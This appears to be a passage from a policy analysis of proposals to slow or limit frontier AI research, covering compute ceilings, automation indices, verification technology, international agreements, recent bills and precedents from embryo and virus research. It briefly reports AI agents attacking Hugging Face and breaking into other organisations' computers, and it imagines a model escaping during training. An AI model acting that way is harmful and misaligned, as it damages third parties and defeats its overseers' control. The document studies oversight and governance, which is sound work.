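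If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, about 32,000 chips perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The data centre's owner knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, so officials can use the owner's figures to check the developer's.

A dishonest developer could report one large training run as several small ones, spread it over several countries, or hide it among the chips that serve customers. A rule that adds up all the training behind a model would prevent the first, but the other two would require checks on the hardware. Because the ceiling covers only training, a developer can also obey it and still get better answers by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question.

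A fixed ceiling weakens over time even if nobody cheats, because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the ceiling took effect, and how many chips could supply it in 90 days.

| Years after the ceiling takes effect | Need falls 3× a year | Chips | Need falls 6× a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
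| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 890 |

After two years at the threefold rate, a developer that uses the full 10²⁶ FLOP gets a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To hold models' ability constant, officials would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year, and each cut would forbid runs that were legal the year before. They would also have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

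*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, takes the threefold rate from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The rate is a historical average, and a single invention can exceed it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

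The sixfold rate is an assumption that no comparable measurement supports. It would mean algorithms were improving about 1.6 times as fast as before. That is plausible if AI is speeding up the research, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing 1.3 to 3 times as fast as they used to. But METR's figure covers all progress, including gains from larger training runs, so it doesn't establish a rate for algorithms. Progress could also slow if researchers run short of chips for experiments or good ideas become harder to find.

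### Caps on automated research

A cap on automated research avoids part of this problem because it restricts the work that produces better algorithms. But automated research has no natural unit of measurement. If a company's agents run on 1,000 chips and launch experiments on another 20,000, a cap on the agents' own chips would not cover most of the work they direct. Counting the experiments too would require a record of who designed each one.

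Staff time is a worse measure because automation reduces the staff time that research needs. An OpenAI researcher now directs almost six days of agent work each working day. If that rose to sixty, staff would spend no more time on automated research than they do now, so a limit on their hours would not slow it. A limit on agent hours per human hour would work better, at least until faster agents did more in an hour. A company could evade either limit by recording research as product development or moving it to a subsidiary.

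In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index along with other measures of the pace of AI development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human help.

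Anthropic placed its work on the scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is the share at AL4. None of the measured work reached AL5.

The company supplied those figures and used its own models to make the ratings. A new model might rate the same records differently, which would change the index even if nobody's work had changed. The index also depends heavily on the line between AL3 and AL4, because more than 90 per cent of the work is at one of those two levels. If many similar tasks crossed that line together, the index would jump after a fairly small improvement in the models.

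A share of 26 per cent need not mean much extra speed. If all tasks took equal time and Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly, the work would still take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher because Claude helps with most of the other work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Human review of code had become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so writing code faster helped less than one might expect.

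Outside evaluators could test the index by having people and another company's model rate a random sample of the records. If the ratings mostly agreed, the index would be good evidence of a trend within Anthropic. It would still be a poor basis for a legal cap, because a company close to the limit could tell its staff to write more detailed instructions so that the same work counted as AL3.

### Capability levels, halts and safety quotas

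Requiring approval at set capability levels is the limit most closely tied to what people fear. A government might let a developer continue training until a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, then require permission to go further or to use the model internally. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, because it would apply regardless of how much compute the developer used.

But somebody has to decide when a model has reached the level. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's judgement that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses. But a regulator would struggle to defend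 in court a decision that depended on two or three employees' answers, and the employees would know what their employer hoped to hear.

A temporary halt looks simpler to enforce because officials need only check that work has stopped. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, so companies can halt work at short notice. OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, whereas a law would have to define both.

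If a halt covered only large training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms with small experiments. If those improvements continued to make training three times as efficient each year, the first run after a six-month halt would need only about 58 per cent as much compute for the same result. A halt that also covered small experiments would prevent these gains but would be much harder to check. In either case, the company could keep using its chips to serve customers, so the delay would hurt it more than idle hardware would.

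The fifth instrument, a duty to move resources to safety work, would restrict less of a developer's research. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12 per cent. Ghaffary describes the same figures as the share for "safety monitoring", a narrower activity. A legal quota would need a definition of safety work that settled such differences, and companies would still argue over whether to count research that makes a model both safer and more useful.

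A safety quota also limits only the share of chips used for other work, so the total can still grow. A company that uses 100,000 chips for research and gives 6 per cent of them to safety has 94,000 left for other work. A 20 per cent quota would reduce that to 80,000. If the company then bought 50,000 more chips, it could use 120,000 for other work and still comply.

### Checking the figures

Officials could enforce many of these rules within one country by ordinary means. They could demand records, question employees and prosecute a company that lied. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, believes domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. International limits are harder, since neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on the other's courts, and current methods would probably mean large-scale inspections or closing data centres. The institute describes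 four kinds of technology that could make checks less intrusive:

- Meters in a data centre record limited signals such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure parts inside the chips help confirm claims about their use without exposing the data.
- Inspectors automatically repeat a small sample of the computations and compare the results.
- A trusted AI system examines secret material, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

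The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, combined several such methods in a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Its system would record each forward pass (one run of data through a model) and match it to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. Several different trusted computers would repeat some of the work. Inspectors would account for the chips' capacity so that a developer could not easily fit an undeclared job between declared ones. They would also isolate the computers from outside networks to prevent leaks.

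Sampling can be an effective check if the records are complete. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of its jobs and inspectors repeated 500 chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But sampling would not detect work on chips that the developer never declared. Repeating a computation also cannot establish why somebody ran it, which matters for a cap on research because the same experiment might help to control a model or to build a stronger one.

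None of these technologies is mature. The Institute for Progress cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, much less than a leading model, so the shortage of people may be the greater obstacle.

### Preparing to slow down

The institute's main contribution is a report on what the United States should do before it knows whether a slowdown is necessary. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) examined the claims behind *Pacing the Frontier* and found evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research. In one open-ended safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per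 cent. The test involved only two people and one problem, but it covered choosing ideas as well as writing code.

The claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on argument than on measurement. Fist and colleagues could not rule out either claim, but noted that as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. Full automation might only keep progress at its existing rate. METR's November finding weakens that doubt for Anthropic, but not necessarily for the whole industry.

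Under the pacing plan, the government would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its chips and researchers from that work to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. A biotechnology company might therefore get more computing power for drug discovery during a slowdown. AI capabilities could still improve much faster than they do now.

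Fist and colleagues judge near-term policies by five criteria:

- They apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- They do not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

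The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. None would restrict American AI research now. The institute proposes a consortium of government and industry that would fund prototypes, build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, and run a contest with prizes for teams that break mock agreements without getting caught. It also recommends raising the annual funding of the Commerce Department's testing centre from about $10 million to at least $84 million. The centre would write guidelines that set risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight. Other recommendations cover defences against cyber and biological attacks, tighter export controls on chips, and talks with China about verification.

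The institute wants companies to publish how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people intervene, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it would leave most of this voluntary and require disclosure mainly about risk management. Under the institute's own plan, the government would need those figures to set a threshold and to know when a company had crossed it, so California's proposal for compulsory reports on automation would fit the plan better.

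### An agreement to halt and a plan to slow down

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think preparation is not enough. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one tenth of the top tier in the Gladstone example, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored. People could still use existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

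Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent in other hardware, would be legal only in monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in almost five years. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold each year, then two years later the same chips could train a model as capable as one at the upper threshold today in under seven months.

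The authors therefore also propose restricting research on algorithms, although they call this controversial and "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than the rules on chips, because someone with a promising idea could still keep it secret.

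The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 may also have become harder to carry out. They wanted AI development to stop before anyone had trained a system that could do much of AI research, because after that, governments would also have to control the use of existing systems, which would take more invasive checks than the draft contains. Anthropic's figures suggest that companies are already close to that point and may have passed it.

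Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would let development continue at a controlled pace. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that he wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

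In *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and data centres' electricity use. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the most capable humans, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

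### Rivals and secret projects

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only around six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and using sanctions or stronger measures against those that refuse.

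China may not want an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI 2040 scenario, points out that China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries, and may not believe that an eight-month American lead in AI threatens it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the country behind usually has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but this also gives the leader a reason to refuse. For both countries to agree, they would probably have to fear the technology itself or be unsure who was ahead.

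The critique is stronger on how the two governments would settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Each country can also destroy the other's computing power if it accepts the loss of its own. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree for months about whether an AI experiment is dangerous. The author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race. It might be, but a government is unlikely to give a rival the power to destroy its data centres without knowing which experiments the agreement allows. MIRI's numerical thresholds are clearer, though a council led by the same two countries could still deadlock.

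The other danger is secret work. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The median estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* is that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 hours, so a fixed ceiling would do little to constrain such a project.

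The planners answer that monitored companies would have far more chips and could stay ahead of a secret project. The plan would let computing power grow but strongly limit progress in algorithms, because a spy can copy an algorithm more easily than a data centre. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly, and the plan's openness about research would help the secret project whenever somebody made a breakthrough.

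### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Delay would also harm people, such as patients who died before AI helped to find a cure. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits, although it would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project claims that a slower path could still bring extraordinary growth. Kokotajlo, who contributed to the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wanted roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a breakneck race. He imagines cures for cancer by 2035 and economies that more than double in a year. Nobody can test those forecasts, so they are weak support for the view that a limit would sacrifice few benefits. The proposal to move chips into medicine and other applications is more persuasive because it would use models that already exist.

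Checking every large data centre would also give governments great power. Under the AI Futures plan, inspectors could read what passes through most AI chips, and only a small, capped share of the chips would handle customers' questions under a firm promise not to store them. According to the critique, governments might keep the access and drop the privacy rules. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would apply to specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, which ordinary phones and laptops do not contain. But much of what people ask an AI system on a laptop goes to a data centre that uses these chips.

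Without an agreement, a few people could end up with even more power. Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built the first superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, and that this is a greater threat than inspectors. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, governments would gain the surveillance now but might not need the protection for a long time. One of the scenario's authors wrote that the plan would still work with much more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models. Negotiators could start from that version and, once the technology for this works, give inspectors only the answers they need.

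## How the wording of limits differs from the wording of regulation

Inspectors can count chips and computations, but they also need a legal text that sets out what developers may do with them. Governments, legislators and campaigners produced many such texts in 2026, and the titles are a poor guide to their effect. Twenty-two leaders signed a call for "control" of frontier models that would leave all current research lawful, while an American bill with "human control" in its name would forbid some current research.

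Six questions help to establish what a text would change:

- Which act does the rule govern?
- When does the duty begin?
- What triggers it?
- Who must prove what?
- How long does the rule last?
- What follows a breach?

### Which act, and from when

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply when a company places a model on the market, meaning that it first supplies the model in the EU, or when it puts a system into service. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university could therefore run such a model for its own scientists without coming under the Act.

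The Act's duties for general-purpose models also cover their development, but only for models that a company sells or means to sell in Europe. Providers generally have to document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "systemic risk". The provider must then test it with simulated attacks, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached the threshold or will reach it, so the notice can be due before training ends.

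Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP in training means tests and paperwork in Europe, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make the training itself unlawful. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one during an initial pause. Taken literally, that would also stop a developer from repairing a fault in a model already on sale.

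Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. They call on companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", but do not define deployment. If it includes use inside the company, testing would have to happen months earlier than if it means release. The word "mandatory" is also odd in a request to companies, because the leaders do not say who would compel companies to test.

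In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), signed at a meeting in Paris on 9 November, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This commitment covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Developers also promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so this promise requires nothing in countries without such standards.

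Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in Paris. The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries, including Britain, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six the day after the meeting. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

Two other texts would limit the research itself. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), three civil-society groups asked governments in September to limit recursive self-improvement, expressly including internal deployment, "until it can be done safely". Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The bill's text was not yet public, so *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relied on CNBC's account of a summary. The bill would also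 set up a federal agency to license the training and deployment of models, so developers would need permission before starting a training run.

### What triggers action, and who must prove what

The leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not name a threshold, and the only consequence they give for crossing one is a meeting. A meeting could be useful, since governments often learn late about what companies have built, but it would not stop anything unless the states agreed on what to do.

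In Paris, the signatories recognised the value of sharing information about control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A model that designed its own successor might well count as such a signal, but the company developing it would see the evidence first and would probably disagree if it considered its process safe.

AI Safety Connect and its partners complain that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party verifies. Anthropic's own threshold shows how difficult verification can be. METR's range of estimates for the company fell on both sides of the threshold, so even an outside investigator with good access could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it.

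When the evidence is that uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Work whose safety is in doubt continues if a regulator has to prove danger, as it would under California's test for emergency orders, but stops if the developer has to prove safety. The campaigners would require developers to "demonstrate that their most capable systems adhere to safety requirements", and Khanna's agency would have to approve self-improvement in advance. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that today's safety methods will be adequate for much stronger systems. A developer required to prove their adequacy this year would probably fail, so a rule worded as a request for evidence could have the effect of a ban.

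The EU's burden is much lighter. A provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may try to persuade the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk. If the provider fails, it has more duties but can keep selling the model.

### How long a rule lasts, and what follows a breach

The AI Act has no end date, which matters little because it lets development continue. An end date matters much more for a law that stops work, but "until it can be done safely" does not give one, and AI Safety Connect does not specify who would decide when that condition was met. In reply to the leaders' call, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. Brakel speaks for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on AI risk. Pressure could start sooner than a law but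 would be easier to ignore.

Khanna's prohibition would last until federal guardrails existed and the new agency approved the activity. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required rules. Both conditions give the executive branch considerable power over how long the limits last. An administration could shorten the pause by hiring fast and writing weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty. A fixed end date would remove that discretion, but the limits might then expire while the danger remained.

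Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also have a model restricted on the market or withdrawn, but the Act gives it no express power to halt a training run.

Breaching the leaders' call or the Paris declaration carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. CeSIA, the French group behind the statement on self-improvement, also thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. Companies that would fight a law may still sign a voluntary text, and the promise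 about shutdown during training is more specific than any earlier requirement on those companies.

Khanna would add criminal penalties for employees who "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems", according to CNBC, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Severe penalties make careful definitions more important, because engineers need to know beforehand which experiments would be crimes.

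### Six verbs

"Control" varies in meaning more than any other word in these texts. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require the largest companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, a supporter of the bill, in a release from Lieu's office. Beall had co-written the Gladstone plan, which would have made some training runs illegal, but in the release he argued that controls would help American AI accelerate.

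People who want faster AI and people who want slower AI could therefore both vote for "control". The other common verbs are less open to opposite readings, though "pace" is still quite open to them until someone specifies a speed.

| Word | What the government commits itself to | What developers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Writing standards and checking that companies meet them | Any research that meets the standards |
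| Control | Making sure that somebody can intervene | Everything, until somebody intervenes |
| Pace | Choosing a rate of progress and finding a way to measure it | Advance at that rate or more slowly |
| Cap | Naming a quantity, counting it and forbidding the excess | Anything under the number |
| Pause | Stopping defined work and deciding what would let it restart | Other work now, and the paused work later |
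| Ban | Stopping defined work with no plan to restart it | Other work |

Politicians do not always use the words this way. Khanna's ban is a pause by these definitions, because approval would end it. The Sanders–Casar bill distinguishes bans from pauses. It would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced development, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In the Paris declaration, a "pause" means a developer pausing its own model, and no government promises to order one. Campaigners use the word "limit", which could mean a cap or a pause.

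Monitoring requires less of a government than any of these. Representatives Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would help federal scientists track how far AI is building AI but would not limit any research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would apply when frontier laboratories "partner with federal evaluators", so a company that declined to cooperate would apparently reveal nothing.

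These American bills will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new Democratic majority's work on AI will take.

### A model that builds its successor

Suppose a laboratory lets an unreleased model design and train its own successor. The run takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over two months, no human approves the design, and no agent escapes. The laboratory uses the new model only for further research and does not sell it. In the table, each proposal is assumed to be in force and to have jurisdiction over the laboratory.

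| Text | Status of the work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lawful; probably not reportable | The company has placed nothing on the market. |
| Leaders' call | Lawful; not reportable | There is no release to test for and no incident to share. |
| Paris declaration | Lawful; perhaps reportable; stoppable by the company | The company keeps a shutdown mechanism and decides when to use it. |
| Statement on RSI | Forbidden above the threshold | The company has not shown that it can do this safely. |
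| Human Control Over AI Act | Forbidden | No agency has approved it. |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Forbidden during the pause | The run exceeds 10²⁵ operations. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lawful; not reportable | The company does not offer the model to others. |
| Commons committee's proposal | Lawful until a regulator pauses it | The regulator could pause high-risk training. |
| California's proposal | Reportable; lawful until the state caps it | The company must disclose its compute for automated AI research, and the state could limit the activity. |

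Some of these answers are less certain than the table suggests. A recital in the AI Act, which helps courts interpret the law, indicates that the general-purpose rules do not apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the successor were then used to build the company's next commercial model, a Commission lawyer could argue that it was essential to a product. The company would answer that the Act exempts development, and its case would be easier to make.

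Khanna's wording may also fail to cover the laboratory's model. He described his target as "AI that can train itself" and admitted that nobody has it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That model trains a different model, and only once, so a defence lawyer might argue that this is neither self-improvement nor recursive. Khanna clearly wants to stop such work, so the drafters would do well to mention successors and to specify that the limit applies even to a single generation.

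If the model escaped halfway through, the company would have a control incident to share under the Paris declaration, but the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to third parties. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but its definitions may exclude much of that attack because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

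If the company sold the successor in Europe, the AI Act would apply to it. The company would have to document the main design choices and the reasons for them, which could reveal that a model had made those choices. But the Act's requirements would be no stricter for that reason, and officials would read the documents after the work was finished.

### Fourteen days for embryos

Governments have limited research before, and British law on human embryos is a clear example. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new techniques. Its 1984 report recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to keep one alive in the laboratory for longer.

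The committee chose the number because at about 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one individual. The members disagreed about an embryo's moral status, and three opposed embryo research altogether, but the majority wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

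Turning the advice into law took six years. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at its second reading in the Commons, but opponents delayed it until its parliamentary time ran out. Scientific bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in the meantime. The government later offered Parliament a choice between a ban and licensed research, and MPs chose research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and deems the streak to have appeared by the end of 14 days. A breach carries up to ten years in prison.

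Under the Act, a regulator judges whether each project is worth licensing, but it can't license anything past day 14. The Gladstone plan would similarly have required licences for training above one amount of compute and prohibited training above a higher amount. This arrangement lets officials use their judgement where a mistake would do less harm, but not where it might do the most.

### A funding pause for dangerous viruses

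The United States tried to limit another kind of biology research based on its risk. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for some of this research that October.

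The pause covered research that scientists could "reasonably" anticipate would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Officials therefore had to predict the results of experiments. The pause at first halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made exceptions for ten of them, including work on MERS.

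The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what should replace the pause. In 2016 the board advised that most gain-of-function studies did not need extra oversight. For studies likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, it recommended expert review before the government decided whether to fund them. The health department adopted this kind of review in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause.

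The argument over definitions continued in 2021, when NIH disclosed that mice in an American-funded experiment in Wuhan had become sicker with an altered bat coronavirus than with the original. NIH called the result unexpected and maintained that the work had not met the definition for special review. Critics such as the biologist Richard Ebright insisted that it was gain-of-function research. The two sides disagreed about what the scientists should have foreseen, though both knew what the scientists had done.

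### Why a count was easier to apply

Warnock later defended choosing a number by saying that everybody can count to fourteen. A clinic records when it mixed egg and sperm, and an inspector can compare that record with the calendar without knowing what the scientists hoped to find. Scientists know in advance when they must stop. People who disagree about the moral status of an embryo can check whether a laboratory has obeyed the law, which helps to explain why the rule lasted.

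The funding pause required a forecast for every project, usually made with help from virologists who had a stake in the field. It also applied only to federal money. That had some effect in virology, where the government funds much of the research, but a similar pause would have little effect on frontier AI, which companies fund themselves.

For more than 25 years the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. AI legislators may not have that advantage. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to move it then grew, and in 2024 Britain's embryo regulator backed an extension to 28 days. The 14 days are counted from fertilisation, but scientists can now also build embryo-like structures from stem cells without it.

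Khanna's proposal would forbid something that companies cannot yet do, just as Parliament's 14-day limit on embryo research did for scientists in 1990. But AI companies could be much closer to the limit than those scientists were and have billions of dollars at stake. A compute threshold would also become outdated faster, because algorithms improve, while the stage an embryo reaches by day 14 does not change. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for annual changes to its threshold.

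Anthropic has proposed a compulsory wait between training a model and using it to train the next one. This resembles the embryo rule more closely, because an inspector could check two dates in a company's records. The rule would still have to define when training ends, since developers keep refining their models, but that is easier than deciding whether a human made a real contribution to the design.

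Better algorithms would also not shorten a wait of 90 days, the longest that Amodei has suggested. If a developer would otherwise start using each model immediately, four successive generations would add 360 days of waiting, however quickly each was trained. The delay would not establish that any model was safe, but it would give people time to examine each one. A further rule would have to specify what they must find before the work could continue.

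### The argument from freedom of research

European law explicitly protects scientific research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says it "shall be free of constraint", and Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research alongside freedom of art and teaching. The AI Act justifies its exemptions partly on the ground that the law "should respect freedom of science". In the United States, the First Amendment strongly protects publication, but courts have never clearly decided how far it protects experiments.

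In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists make the best progress when they choose their own problems and adjust to one another's published results, because no central authority knows enough to choose for them. Applied to AI, this means officials who restrict research will sometimes forbid an experiment that would have shown how to control a dangerous model. They may also protect established companies or suppress work that embarrasses the government.

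Supporters of limits can reply that an industrial training run has little in common with the activity Polanyi defended. It costs far more, and the company usually keeps the main results secret, so other scientists cannot check or build on them. It can also harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. Freedom of research has never included a right to cause such harm. Scientists who test drugs on people need their consent, and those who work with dangerous pathogens need secure laboratories, whatever they hope to discover.

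The reply works best for a limit on large training runs that leaves everyone free to think, write and publish. It is much weaker for the Gladstone plan's suggestion that an agency might block publication of efficient algorithms, and for the restrictions on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose. Both would restrict ideas, including those of academics who had never trained a large model.

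Low thresholds raise a similar problem. A university department could own 16 chips, which would reach Scher and colleagues' lower threshold within weeks. The same chips would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would restrict hardly anyone outside large companies and governments.

But small experiments also improve algorithms, so a limit that exempted them all would slow progress less than its supporters hope. Extending the limit to them would restrict the kind of inquiry that freedom of research is meant to protect. European legislators could start with the cases that are easier to tell apart. They could keep the AI Act's exemption for ordinary research but withdraw it from training runs above a set size in which an AI system designs its successor, whether or not the company means to sell the result.
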